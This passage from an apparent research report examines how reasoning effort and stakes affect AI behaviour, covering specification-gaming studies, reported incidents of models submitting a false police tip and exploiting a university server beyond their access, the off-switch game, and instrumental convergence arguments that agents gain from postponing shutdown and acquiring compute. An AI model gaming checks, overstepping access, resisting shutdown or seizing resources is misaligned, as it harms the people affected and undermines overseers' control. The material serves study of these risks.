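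*What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) points out that the same menu of effort levels can work in different ways. OpenAI trained its GPT-OSS models to respond to effort keywords in their instructions, while Qwen3 enforces its limits by interrupting the reasoning. Another model, Inkling, was trained with a penalty for every token, which plays the same role as c, the cost of a computation, in the theory. *e1* (2025) reports that training with such a penalty is very sensitive to the penalty's size, and presents an alternative that doesn't need a fixed one.

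None of these mechanisms depends on how much the answer matters. The user can make up for this by choosing high effort for a question about a medicine and low effort for a recipe, so that the model thinks harder when more is at stake even if it would not do so on its own.

Models are not yet good at choosing their own effort level. When Sun and colleagues had models pick a level from the description of a task, the results were no better overall than with a random choice. A simpler rule, starting at the lowest level and retrying at the highest if a check found the answer wrong, worked better. Across eight models and four benchmarks, it solved at least as many tasks as always using the highest level. But the rule needs a reliable check, and it raises effort only after a wrong answer, regardless of the stakes.

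### A ceiling or a multiplier

Choosing a higher effort level may not make a model think for longer. Hu and Wang (2026), in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, gave two models, GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B, six kinds of reasoning problem at three effort levels. On arithmetic, the models wrote about the same amount at every level. On tasks that called for longer reasoning, the level mattered more, but length still varied much more between tasks than between levels. The models wrote more on the kinds of problem that take people longer, with a correlation of about 0.89 at every level. Hu and Wang concluded that the effort level sets an upper limit on length, and that training largely fixes how much a model writes about each problem.

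This conclusion may hold only for problems that need little reasoning. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) found that the setting substantially changed how much the same two models wrote in a different test. In *Can LLMs in Draft-Verify-Revise Pipelines Resolve Deictic Ambiguity?* (2026), no model's average reasoning became shorter as the level rose, though one model's longest average was about seven times another's.

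Sun and colleagues found that, for newer models, the effort setting acts more like a fixed multiplier than a ceiling. On tasks that GPT-5.6-sol solved at every level, moving from low to extra-high effort still raised the average cost by a factor of 2.5 on one benchmark and 4.5 on another. A model that stopped once it had a good answer would have gained nothing from a higher ceiling on these tasks. A worried user who chooses the highest level may get no extra thought if the setting is a ceiling, but pays for extra thought even on easy questions if it is a multiplier.

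### What counts as stakes for a language model

The theory measures stakes by the agent's own objective. A language model has no explicit list of payoffs, though its training reward served as a kind of objective. If every correct answer earned the same reward, training gave the model no incentive to learn that some answers matter more than others.

A model may still represent how serious a request is. *Can You Trust an LLM with Your Life-Changing Decision?* (2025) identifies a pattern of internal activity associated with high-stakes requests. Adding this pattern while the model answered everyday questions, such as whether to take a walk or stretch, made its answers more cautious and hesitant. Subtracting it while the model answered serious questions made its answers more confident. The model evidently represents something like seriousness, but a more cautious answer does not imply longer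 reasoning.

Researchers can also state payoffs in the prompt and see what changes. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) reports that multiplying all the payoffs in games by a common factor changed how often five models cooperated, by up to 64 percentage points for Grok, but often in opposite directions. Such scaling only changes the units, so it should not change which action is best. The numbers clearly influenced the models, but this is poor evidence that the models treated them as stakes.

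Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Effort*, found that offering models money had no detectable effect on their accuracy. They gave 23 models eight tasks that economists use to measure human effort, such as adding numbers and counting zeros. The models got 68.6% right when promised 50 cents per correct answer and 68.1% when told there was no pay. Models write more on harder problems, so the researchers' conclusion that a model always exerts its maximum effort is too strong. The experiment also limited each response to 2,048 tokens and fixed any adjustable effort setting at high, which left little room for extra thought. And since the models received no money, the promise may not have created any stakes for them.

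The wording of an incentive can affect how long a model's reasoning is. In *Do LLMs Know They Are Being Tested?* (2025), GPT-OSS-20B wrote about 546 more characters of hidden reasoning when the prompt rewarded caution than when it rewarded confident, concise answers. But each condition had only 24 runs, and the two prompts asked for different kinds of answer without changing the stakes.

### An exam with points for each question

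Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Hard, Not Smart*, tested whether models think more about questions that are worth more points. They gave seven models mathematics exams with 5, 10 or 20 questions and told them to maximize their total score. Each model saw all the questions and their point values at the start, had one token budget for the whole exam, and could answer in any order or skip questions.

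A rational candidate should weigh a question's points against its chance of success and the tokens it takes. A 12-point question that takes 3,000 tokens and has a 50% chance of success returns an average of 2 points per 1,000 tokens. A 4-point question that takes 600 tokens and has a 90% chance returns 6, so the candidate should do that one first. But if points are unrelated to difficulty, a rational candidate should still tend to put more effort into questions with more points.

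Fan and colleagues used the question labels in each model's reasoning to estimate how many tokens it spent on each question. The table shows the average correlations between tokens spent and each question's point value, position and difficulty. A correlation of 1 would be a perfect match, 0 means no relation, and a negative correlation with position means the model spent fewer tokens on later questions. The researchers assigned random scores from 1 to 15 when testing point value, but every question was worth the same when they tested position and difficulty.

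| Questions in the exam | Effort and point value | Effort and position | Effort and difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.00 | −0.17 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 0.04 | −0.38 | 0.26 |
| 20 | 0.11 | −0.48 | 0.11 |

The models mostly worked through the exam in order and ran short of tokens before the end. The five smaller models did substantial work on 80% of the questions in the shortest exams but on only 40% in the longest. In the 20-question exams, all seven models would have scored higher, by an average of 5 points, if each question had received an equal share of the budget.

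Fan and colleagues tested whether the models chose worthwhile questions to work on. They had each model answer every question separately with a large token budget, and used the results to estimate how many points per token it could earn on each one. In 10-question exams with random point values, the questions a model worked on overlapped with the most worthwhile ones no more than chance would predict. About a third of the tokens went to questions that the model got wrong even with the large budget.

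Telling the models to plan did not fix this. In the 20-question exams, a planning prompt raised the share of questions that the five smaller models worked on from 40% to 54%, but the correlation between effort and value fell from 0.16 to 0.08. Fan and colleagues also gave the two strongest models exams in which the easiest questions were worth the most. When the hard questions came first, the models still tended to start with them, and they scored 16 to 19 percentage points lower than when the easy questions came first. In a smaller test on computer code, models also neglected point values.

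Fan and colleagues tested five smaller models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and DeepSeek-V4 Flash and Pro. They tested no models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so the best models may do better. They also fixed the token budget, so the experiment shows how models divide their effort, but not whether they would think longer if the whole exam mattered more.

### Training models to weigh the cost of thinking

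Longer reasoning does not by itself make a model better at deciding how much to investigate. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (2026) tested GPT-OSS-20B in a game where it gathered evidence and then made a choice. High reasoning effort reduced its losses from using the evidence badly by 10.9 percentage points, but reduced its losses at the gathering stage by only 3.0, even though it wrote far more at that stage.

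Several groups have therefore tried to train this skill. In *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues (2024) based their reward on the value of computation. The model wrote four chains of reasoning for each question. The researchers scored each chain by how much it raised the log probability of the right answer, minus a fixed penalty per token. They trained the model on the chains that scored above average, then repeated the process. Compared with a standard method that keeps any reasoning that leads to a right answer, this reduced the number of tokens by 23% in one model and 32% in another, with accuracy at least as high.

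Because the gain is logarithmic, raising the chance of a right answer from 2% to 8% earns as much as raising it from 20% to 80%, although the second adds ten times as many right answers. The reward also has no term for how much a question matters. A designer could add one by multiplying the gain by the question's point value. This is equivalent to dividing the token penalty by that value, by the scaling result proved earlier.

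Zhao, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *ROI-Reasoning*, trained a small model for exams like Fan and colleagues'. Each exam had three problems and one token budget, and before each problem the model predicted how many tokens it would need or decided to skip. In the last stage of training, it earned a point only if both the answer and the prediction were right. With a budget of 512 tokens, training raised its average score out of 3 from 0.15 to 0.93 when the harder problems came early, and from 0.55 to 1.08 when the easier ones came first. The order of the problems mattered much less after training, so models don't inevitably waste their budget on the first questions. But every problem was worth the same, so the model could learn only about difficulty and length.

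*Learning When to Think* (Kassenaar, Yang and François-Lavet, 2026) trains a model to begin each answer by choosing almost no reasoning, short reasoning or long reasoning. A correct answer with little reasoning earned up to 1.3 points, with less for longer answers, and a correct answer with long reasoning always earned 1. The model learned to save long reasoning for harder problems. It wrote 41% fewer tokens on a standard mathematics test, and its accuracy fell only from 79.6% to 78.2%. An earlier version, trained on problems of roughly equal difficulty, settled on a single mode because it had no differences in difficulty to learn from. A model trained only on questions of equal value seems just as unlikely to learn to respond to stakes.

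In *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation for Reasoning LLMs via Constrained Policy Optimization*, Zhai, Li and colleagues (2026) instead trained a separate program to choose how many answers, from 1 to 16, a model should write before it takes the most common one. The ideal choice maximizes accuracy minus a penalty for each answer. They proved that the total number of answers under this rule cannot rise as the penalty rises, which matches the earlier proof about rational agents. On competition problems, DeepSeek-V3 reached 56.2% accuracy with the program, averaging 1.9 answers per question, compared with 51.7% when it always wrote two. The program responds to how much extra answers help, but a designer could make it respond to stakes as well by weighting accuracy by the importance of each question.

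### Longer reasoning and specification gaming

Longer reasoning is dangerous only if it leads to worse actions, whatever causes it. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) describes eight settings built to allow specification gaming, in which a model gets a high score by doing something its users or developers did not intend. In one, a sales agent can reach its quota only by recording an invalid sale. In another, a model has to summarize several articles, but one file is empty, and the model can pass the check by inventing a summary. Other settings include a customer-service agent that can withhold the rating link from angry customers, and programming problems with an incorrect test.

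All six models with adjustable effort gamed more often at high effort than at low, though the error bars overlapped for three of them. Each model had at least one setting in which more effort led to less gaming. In the sales setting, for example, the Claude models gamed less with more effort, while o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gamed more. When Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues ran the two Claude models with no reasoning, the models gamed at least as often as they did at high effort, so a little reasoning may be safer for them than either none or a lot.

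Training had a larger effect than the effort setting. The researchers compared four pairs of models, in which the second model was the first with added reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. The second model's rate of gaming was 32% to 170% higher. On average, the rate rose by 301% in the programming settings and by 43% in the others. Some of the increase reflects greater ability, because the earlier models sometimes could not get far enough in the more complicated tasks to game them.

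These exploits are very different from flooding a workplace. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues made them easy to carry out so that weaker models could attempt them too. The experiment therefore mainly measures whether a model will use a readily available exploit. It provides less evidence about whether longer reasoning uncovers exploits the model would otherwise miss, as in the earlier calculation with one exploit among 100 candidates.

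Sun and colleagues' results come closer to showing a wider search. They gave GPT-5.6-sol software problems to fix, but the software's history could contain the official solution. The model read that solution on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at extra-high effort. When the researchers removed the history and restricted internet access, the model still tried to look up the answer online on 9.1% of tasks at low effort and 68.2% at extra-high effort. At extra-high effort, it solved 59.1% of tasks with these restrictions, down from 77.3% without them. Higher effort led the model to a kind of solution it seldom tried at low effort, although looking up an answer is a familiar shortcut, not an extreme solution.

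Higher effort also made the eight models in this study check their work more, but the checks could miss important mistakes. GLM-5.2 passed a task to clean up a software project at lower effort. At maximum effort it ran more checks but failed, because it also rewrote the project's history and deleted a record it was supposed to keep.

### When longer reasoning makes a choice more sensible

In other decisions, longer reasoning brings models closer to what people would do. For *When Protection Overrides Consequences*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) wrote 285 short dilemmas in which a person or animal is in little danger but an object will soon be damaged. In one, a healthy dog is standing in five centimeters of water when an e-book reader falls in, and the model must say which it would deal with first. Four human raters chose the object every time. The table shows how often eight models chose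 the person or animal.

| Model | Lowest effort | Highest effort |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 31% | 3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 14% | 7% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 18% | 6% |
| Kimi K3 | 17% | 5% |
| MiniMax M3 | 44% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 7% | 8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 47% | 28% |
| dots3-note-prev | 32% | 18% |

Most of GPT-5.6 Sol's improvement came from moving from no reasoning to low effort, which reduced the rate from 31% to 6%.

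Longer reasoning had the opposite effect on Qwen3.5-27B in a follow-up test with eight dilemmas in which models often chose the person or animal. Li and colleagues first asked the model about each risk separately. Even when it correctly answered that the object was at greater risk, it chose the person or animal 58% of the time with reasoning and 23% without. It also made this choice less often when the researchers cut its reasoning short.

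Part of the explanation is that models often write down a general rule, such as that living beings come before property. When researchers inserted such a rule into the reasoning of four models, the models chose the person or animal 19 to 38 percentage points more often. A factual reminder about the risks changed their choices by about 5 points at most. Longer reasoning can therefore help a model compare the consequences better, or give it more opportunity to state a rule that overrides the comparison.

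### An experiment that is still missing

No published experiment appears to have varied the stated stakes and measured both how long a model reasons and how extreme its solution is. The deadline studies described earlier kept the payoffs fixed, and the studies of specification gaming varied effort but not stakes.

Such an experiment would not be hard to run. *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (2026) already varies the stakes of a request while keeping the source material the same. The model helps expand a student's notes on chest injuries in one version and update a hospital's emergency protocol in the other. Researchers could do the same with tasks that have both ordinary solutions and hidden exploits, let the model decide when to stop, and record how much it writes, how many plans it considers and which one it chooses. They could then repeat the test with a fixed token budget. If higher stakes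 led to more exploits only when the model could reason for longer, the extra reasoning would be the likely cause. If exploits increased just as much with the fixed budget, the description of the stakes would probably be changing the model's choices in some other way.

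## Stakes for the AI and stakes for people

An experiment like the one just proposed would vary how much a request matters to people. The theory of metareasoning concerns how much it matters to the agent, which can be very different. The fourth step of the argument from high stakes assumes that the two rise together, so that an agent thinks hardest when people have the most to lose.

### Harm that the objective leaves out

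An agent values a computation only by its effect on the agent's own score. A harm that the objective leaves out does not change the score, so helping to prevent that harm does not make a computation more valuable to the agent.

Suppose a hospital asks an agent to free up space on a server. The agent's score is the amount of space it frees, minus a little for the time it takes. Deleting either of two folders would free the same amount. One contains old cafeteria menus and the other the only copy of the patients' allergy records. The agent could open the folders to find out which is which, but their contents don't affect its score, and opening them takes time. The agent therefore deletes one without looking, however many patients the hospital has.

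Raising the agent's own stakes would not help. If it earned a thousand times as many points per gigabyte, it would look harder for things to delete but would still have no reason to find out what they contained. A warning would not help either, because an agent that knew what was in the folders would still not care which one it deleted.

A harm that the objective omits can still matter indirectly if it affects something the objective counts. If technicians would respond to the loss of the records by restoring every deleted file, the agent would lose its points, so it would have a reason to look before deleting. But it could also keep its points by hiding the loss from the technicians.

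### Four combinations

A task can have high stakes for the agent, for people, for both or for neither. In the table, the stakes for people are how much the ordinary plans for a task differ in giving people what they want.

| Who has a lot at stake | Example | Predicted search | Main danger to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent and people | An agent plans a town's flood defenses, and its score falls with every damaged home | Wide | An extreme solution, if the objective is flawed |
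| Only the agent | An agent earns an enormous score for filling a cauldron that nobody urgently needs | Wide | An extreme solution |
| Only people | An agent frees up space on the hospital's server | Short | Haste and neglect |
| Neither | An agent picks a color for a chart | Short | Very little |

In the cauldron example, people have little at stake at the start, because it hardly matters to them whether the cauldron is full. They have a lot at stake once the agent considers causing a flood. The danger comes from the agent's search, so a manager who supervised only important tasks would not supervise this one.

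An AI and the people it affects can both have a lot at stake in a decision and still have different goals. A hospital might score a surgical planning program by how many patients are alive 30 days after their operations. The program has as much at stake as the patients do, but it could raise its score by turning away the sickest people or by postponing deaths until day 31. Arbital gives a more drastic example, in which an agent that makes people as safe as possible leaves them with no freedom.

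When only people have a lot at stake, a short search does not protect them. Deleting a folder is an ordinary way to free up space, and probably the first that the agent would think of, so an agent that searches only briefly can still cause harm if it does not check the plan.

Haste and neglect can also occur separately. An agent with a lot at stake may think for hours about its score and still never examine a harm that its objective omits.

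Designers can bring the two kinds of stakes closer together by giving the agent more points for tasks that matter more to people. Suppose one task in ten is important to the agent and one in ten is important to people. If the two are unrelated, only one task in a hundred is important to both, and nine in a hundred are important only to people. Awarding points this way would move those nine into the first row of the table. The agent would be less hasty with them, but it would also search more widely for plans that score well on an objective that may be flawed.

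### A check that the agent skips

Suppose an agent is about to install an update on a city's ambulance dispatch system. The update has a 5% chance of containing a fault, which would lower the agent's score by 0.2 and cause people a loss of 100. The agent can run a check that would find the fault and let the agent fix it, but the check takes time worth 0.02.

On average, the check improves the agent's score by 0.01 and spares people a loss of 5. The agent compares 0.01 with 0.02 and skips the check. It would make the same calculation even if the fault would cause people a loss of 100,000.

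Now suppose the designers add people's losses to the objective with a weight of w, on a scale where a weight of 1 would match what people want. The check is then worthwhile if

0.01 + 5w > 0.02

so w must be above 0.002. The agent runs the check even if it cares 400 times less about people's losses than it should. A very small weight is enough here because the check takes so little time compared with the harm it prevents.

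The agent would also run the check if its own payoffs more than doubled or the check took less than half as long. People would then avoid the harm only because the same fault happens to lower the agent's score.

The agent needs a larger weight if avoiding the harm lowers its score. Suppose the fault does not affect the score, but fixing it means installing an older version that scores 0.3 less. An agent that already knew about the fault would fix it if 100w were more than 0.3, which requires a weight above 0.003. The check is worthwhile only if 5% of (100w − 0.3) is more than 0.02, which requires a weight above 0.007. An agent with a weight of 0.005 would therefore protect people if somebody told it about the fault, but would not check for the fault on its own.

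A penalty can replace a weight. In the original example, suppose the city deducts 0.3 points whenever a fault harms people. The check is then worth 0.025, so the agent runs it. If the city detects only half of these faults, the check is worth 0.0175, and the agent skips it again. Designers also have to know about a harm before they can give it a weight or a penalty, so the harms nobody thought of are the most likely to be left out.

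### A false tip to the police

An incident from July 2026 resembles the case where only people have a lot at stake. Anthropic had given Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, the routine job of making up example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carrying them out. One page was about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and had a police tip form. The model submitted a tip saying it might have seen someone "matching the description" near the scene, although the site gave no description of the killer.

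Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists the false tip as a case of submitting a sensitive form on a real website, and describes the real-world impact of the cases found as minimal. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to the police. The police department pointed out that such cases involve grieving families and investigators still looking for answers. Anthropic did not discover the submission until September 28, more than two months later.

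The incident shows that an unimportant task can lead a model to do something that matters to people outside the task, even if the action is as ordinary as filling in a web form. Both points fit the prediction of haste and neglect.

The incident is much weaker evidence about the cause. To establish neglect in the theory's sense, researchers would need to know whether the model considered the effect on the police and whether that effect influenced its choice. They can't learn either from one submitted form. As the previous section explained, it also isn't clear what counts as stakes for a language model. Nor does the incident show how often such things happen, because companies publish the runs that went wrong.

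There are at least two other explanations. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms. The model may have assumed that anything not on the list was allowed. Anthropic thinks the model seems to have been producing example content and was not trying to mislead anyone. If so, it may not have realized that a real person could read the message.

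A mistaken belief like this can produce the same behavior as indifference. Suppose the agent in the ambulance example gives people's losses their full weight but thinks the chance of a fault is only one in 10,000. It values the check at about 0.01 and skips it, just as an agent that ignored people's losses would. Raising the weight would do little to change the behavior of an agent that doesn't know it is dealing with the real world.

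In September 2026, Anthropic examined incidents in which Claude models had attacked real computer systems during cybersecurity exercises. Its researchers edited the record of one run to make it clearer that the model, Claude Mythos 5, was not in a simulation. The model acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm but still attacked. In some of the original incidents, however, the models had tried to stop the task.

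Most of the other actions in Anthropic's October report look more like wide search than haste. For example, Bot Mutiny describes how Claude Mythos Preview could not reach a university's online tool that it needed for a scientific analysis. It found a script on the university's server that would return any file, used it to copy the script's own code, found a flaw in that code and then ran commands on the server. Anthropic calls this behavior persistence, meaning that the model works around a restriction when it should stop. The analysis was not an emergency, so the task's importance to people was a poor guide to how far the model would go to finish it.

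### Making the agent unsure of its objective

Designers cannot give a weight to a harm they haven't thought of. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and others have proposed making the agent uncertain about its objective, so that it treats people as a source of information about what it should do.

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2017) analyzed a simple version in *The Off-Switch Game*. A robot can carry out a plan, switch itself off, or propose the plan to a person who can switch it off. The robot's aim is to do what is best for the person, but it is unsure how good the plan is by that standard. Let U be the worth of the plan to the person, with 0 for switching off. If the person always judges correctly, letting the person decide gains the robot

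E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

where E means the average over the robot's beliefs. This is the value of perfect information for an agent with one uncertain option and a fallback worth 0. It is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks that the plan could be either good or bad.

Suppose the robot thinks the plan is equally likely to be worth 10 or −8. Acting at once has an expected value of 1. If the robot asks first, the person allows the plan only if it is good, which raises the expected value to 5. Asking therefore gains 4, and the robot should ask unless the time and trouble of asking outweigh that gain.

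Higher stakes make this robot more careful. If all the payoffs were 100 times as large, asking would gain 400. Whatever matters to people also matters to the robot, so the row of the table where only people have a lot at stake is much less likely to apply to it.

Even slight uncertainty could prevent the neglect in the ambulance example. Suppose the agent thinks its objective is probably complete, but sees a 1% chance that people's losses should count in full. Those losses then have an expected weight of 0.01, five times the minimum weight at which the agent would run the check.

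*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) suggests a source for an agent's uncertainty about its objective. The agent treats the objective it receives as evidence about what the designers wanted in the situations they had in mind. In one example, a designer writes an objective for a robot that crosses grass and dirt paths to reach a target, without considering that it might encounter lava. A robot that took the objective literally might walk straight through the lava. But the objective would have worked equally well in the original settings however bad lava was, so a robot using inverse reward design would be uncertain how bad it was and, if it planned cautiously, would go around. In simulations, robots using this method entered lava far less often than robots that followed the written objective.

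The same reasoning could help with the cauldron. If the designers were thinking only of carrying buckets, their objective is no evidence of how they feel about a flooded room. So the agent should be most uncertain about the strangest plans, and should gain the most from asking about them.

### When the agent becomes confident

Yudkowsky and others object that this protection disappears as the agent learns. In the example with payoffs of 10 and −8, the value of asking is 8 times the chance that the plan is bad, as long as the robot would otherwise go ahead. When the robot is 99% sure that the plan is good, asking gains 0.08. If a question takes time worth 0.1, the robot stops asking once it is more than 98.75% sure. Higher stakes raise this threshold, to 99.9875% if the payoffs are 100 times as large.

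If the person can make mistakes, asking stops being useful at a lower level of confidence. Suppose the person judges plans correctly only 90% of the time. Once the robot is more than about 88% sure that the plan is good, it would go ahead even if the person said no, because it would think the person was probably mistaken. The answer could not change its choice, so asking has no value, however high the stakes. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues found that a robot has a reason to defer to a fallible person only if it is uncertain enough compared with how often the person makes mistakes.

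The objection is about robots that are confident and wrong. A robot that is confident and right has no need to ask, since the person would only approve its plan or wrongly forbid it. But if a robot's designers never included the possibility that people dislike wet floors, the robot gives that possibility no weight, and no amount of learning will change this. Ryan Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018) gives examples in which such errors remove a robot's incentive to obey a shutdown command.

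Designers could try to have the robot consider a broad range of possibilities, and to detect when that range is too narrow. In *Should Robots Be Obedient?* (2017), Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggested checking how often a robot would overrule a person early on, when it has learned little and should mostly obey. Frequent disagreement at that stage is a sign that its model leaves out something the person cares about. They concluded that a robot should sometimes depart from orders but err on the side of obeying them.

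Carey suggested looking for designs in which shutdown depends on a small component that engineers can verify, so that shutdown works even if the robot's beliefs about people are wrong. This seems safer for shutdown, but it doesn't give the agent a reason to look for unnoticed harms, whereas uncertainty about its objective does, as long as that uncertainty lasts.

### When the objectives agree

If the agent's objective matches what people want, people benefit when it searches widely under high stakes. In the ambulance example, an agent that gave people's losses their full weight would value the check at 5.01 and would run it even if it took 250 times as long.

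Arbital calls an agent "full coverage" if its objective includes everything that people care about. Such an agent has no neglected variable to push to an extreme. Its plans might still look odd, but only because nobody had thought of them. For example, it might protect a town from a flood by breaching a levee above some empty fields. Limiting this agent's search would make people less safe. However, Arbital describes such an objective as very hard to build, so the practical question is how closely an objective must approximate full coverage.

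As a rough illustration, suppose the agent from the earlier example, which keeps thinking of new plans, is now planning an evacuation. A perfect plan would save 1,000 lives, and each new plan is equally likely to save any number up to 1,000. At ordinary stakes the agent accepts the first plan in the top 10%, which saves 950 lives on average. At stakes 100 times as high, it searches until it finds one in the top 1%, which saves 995 on average. If the objective is sound, the longer search saves an average of 45 more people.

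But suppose a few plans exploit a flaw in the objective, so they score higher than all the other plans but save nobody. The longer search examines about ten times as many plans, so it is about ten times as likely to find one of these. It still saves more lives on average if fewer than about one plan in 1,900 is an exploit. If exploits are more common, people would be better off with the agent that stopped sooner.

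## Why a bounded agent may want more compute and time

An agent that finds a search would take too much time or computing power (compute) can abandon the search or try to ease those limits. It might rent a second processor, rewrite its code to run faster, or persuade someone to move a deadline. So far, this report has treated the limits as fixed. If the agent can change them, compute becomes one more thing it can acquire, and the theory of metareasoning implies what it is worth to the agent.

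### What cheaper thinking is worth

Suppose an agent carries out N computations on average, each of which reduces its utility by c, and can lower c by a small amount δ. If it kept thinking exactly as before, it would gain δN on average. It may gain a little more by thinking for longer, but its total gain can't exceed δ times the new average number of computations. Otherwise, the new way of thinking would have been better even before c was lowered. When δ is small, the two averages are close, so the reduction is worth about δN.

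The expected number of computations cannot fall as the stakes rise, so neither can the value of cutting the cost of each computation. How quickly that value grows depends on the problem. In the earlier example of an untried option whose success rate is either one third or two thirds, the agent ran about 14 simulations on average at a cost of 0.001 each, and about 36 when the stakes were a hundred times as high. Lowering the cost by 0.0001 is worth about 0.0014 in the first case and 0.0036 in the second, so a hundredfold rise in the stakes makes the cut only about 2.6 times as valuable.

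The fast and slow algorithms from the section on stopping differ more sharply in how much they gain from a faster machine. Doubling the machine's speed halves the delay from each step. At stakes of 1, this is worth 0.025 with the fast algorithm and 0.084 with the slow one. At stakes of 100, it is worth 0.048 with the fast algorithm and 1.81 with the slow one. The slow algorithm gains more because its answer is still far from perfect when it stops.

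Extra time is valuable for the same reason. Suppose the stakes are 100 and somebody has told the agent to stop after five minutes. A sixth minute would be worth about 0.4 with the fast algorithm and about 3.9 with the slow one. Shutdown is also a deadline, so an agent that could use more time can gain by postponing it.

### The most that unlimited compute can be worth

An agent cannot gain more from computing than the value of perfect information, even if computing is free and unlimited, so it should never give up more than that for compute. Hay and colleagues used this value to bound the expected number of computations.

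In the example with a safe option worth 1/2 and an untried one, the value of perfect information is 0.125. If each simulation subtracts 0.05, the agent does best to run one, which gives it an expected total of about 0.533. Unlimited simulations without this deduction would raise the total to 0.625, so they are worth about 0.092 to the agent. This is less than 0.125 because the agent can already gain about 0.033 by running one simulation with the deduction.

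The cauldron agent already has a plan with a 99.9% chance of success, so even unlimited compute is worth at most 0.1% of the value it places on a full cauldron. If that value is a million units, the agent should give up at most 1,000 units for that compute.

This limits what the agent will give up for more compute, but not how much compute it will take. If it can use other people's idle computers while giving up almost nothing, it may take over thousands of them for a tiny gain. The limit also applies to each decision separately. An agent that has to fill 10,000 cauldrons could use the same computers for all of them, so it should be willing to give up as much as the value of ten full cauldrons to get those computers.

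If an agent's objective has no maximum, there is no limit to how much it could gain from more compute. Suppose the agent's score is the number of buckets it delivers. It knows a plan that delivers 4,000, and it thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that enough computing would uncover a plan that delivers a billion. Unlimited compute is then worth about a million buckets in expectation, 250 times what its current plan delivers.

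### Why many goals might favor more resources

The AI researcher Steve Omohundro made a broader argument that does not depend on the details of any one decision. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), he claimed that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will tend to improve themselves, protect themselves and acquire resources unless their designers counteract these tendencies. A 2008 talk about the paper, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), uses the example of a robot whose only goal is to play chess. The robot can play more and better chess with more energy, matter and time, and none once somebody switches it off. Better algorithms are especially valuable because they help with every later game.

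Omohundro argues informally, without a proof. He assumes that the system acts to achieve a goal and that, as it improves itself, it comes to behave like an agent that maximizes expected utility.

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, stated the general idea as the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that some things would help an agent achieve almost any final goal in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* lists more powerful hardware, better algorithms and basic resources among them. Bostrom avoids the word "drive" because it suggests an urge. Most people file their tax returns to avoid trouble that would interfere with their other goals, and a machine could likewise acquire computers to serve its goals without feeling any urge to do so.

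Two groups have since proved mathematical versions of the argument. In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) describe a universe divided into regions, where an agent chooses the plan with the highest total score across all regions. Suppose the agent doesn't care what happens in one region, could gather resources there without any lasting loss of resources, and could use them to score higher elsewhere than it otherwise could. Every optimal plan then involves taking something from that region. The result still holds if the agent cares slightly about the region, as long as it has more to gain elsewhere.

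In the toy example, each region is a row of cells set to 0 or 1. The agent wants 1s, and it can destroy a cell to get the energy to change another. It destroys all the cells, or all but one, in a region it doesn't care about. In a region it does care about, it changes or destroys nearly every 0. The agent therefore disturbs both kinds of region, even if people living there want them left alone.

The theorems assume an agent that finds the best plan without effort. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that their model does not suit bounded agents, and suggest that an extended version might show an incentive to acquire computing power. The value calculated above is a simple form of that incentive.

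The other proof comes from Alexander Turner and colleagues' 2021 paper *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, which Thorstad (2026) explains and criticizes in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. Turner and colleagues measured the power of a situation by how well an agent could do from there, averaged over many possible objectives. Suppose one door leads to permanent shutdown and another to a room where the agent can choose among three permanent states. If the four states have different rewards, assigned at random, the best state is behind the second door three times out of four. Turner and colleagues proved a much more general result of this kind about agents that choose optimally. They also conjectured that such agents would tend to gather resources at the expense of others.

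### Objections and replies

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow objects in *Instrumental Divergence* that a resource can be useful to have without being worth the trouble of getting. Gallow admits that a billion dollars would be helpful but has no plans to become a billionaire, because trying would take too much time and would probably fail. Likewise, a machine whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible should go to the shop, because building a better computer first would delay the delivery.

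Gallow also calculated what an agent would do if its desires were random. It would tend to leave less to chance, keep its present desires and choose options that give it more choices later. Gallow found no general tendency to acquire resources or improve its own thinking. Improving its thinking might even leave more to chance, since the agent can't predict what it will decide afterward. A preference for more choices can also lead an agent to take risks. In one game Gallow describes, an agent with random desires would be likely to play Russian roulette, because surviving leads to another choice while the safe option ends the game.

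Thorstad accepts that power can be useful for many goals but argues that this is far from enough to justify fears of catastrophe. A person may want money and still refuse to rob a bank, even with no chance of being caught, because they care about other things too. To justify those fears, one has to show that an AI would value power so much, and people so little, that it would disempower humanity to get it.

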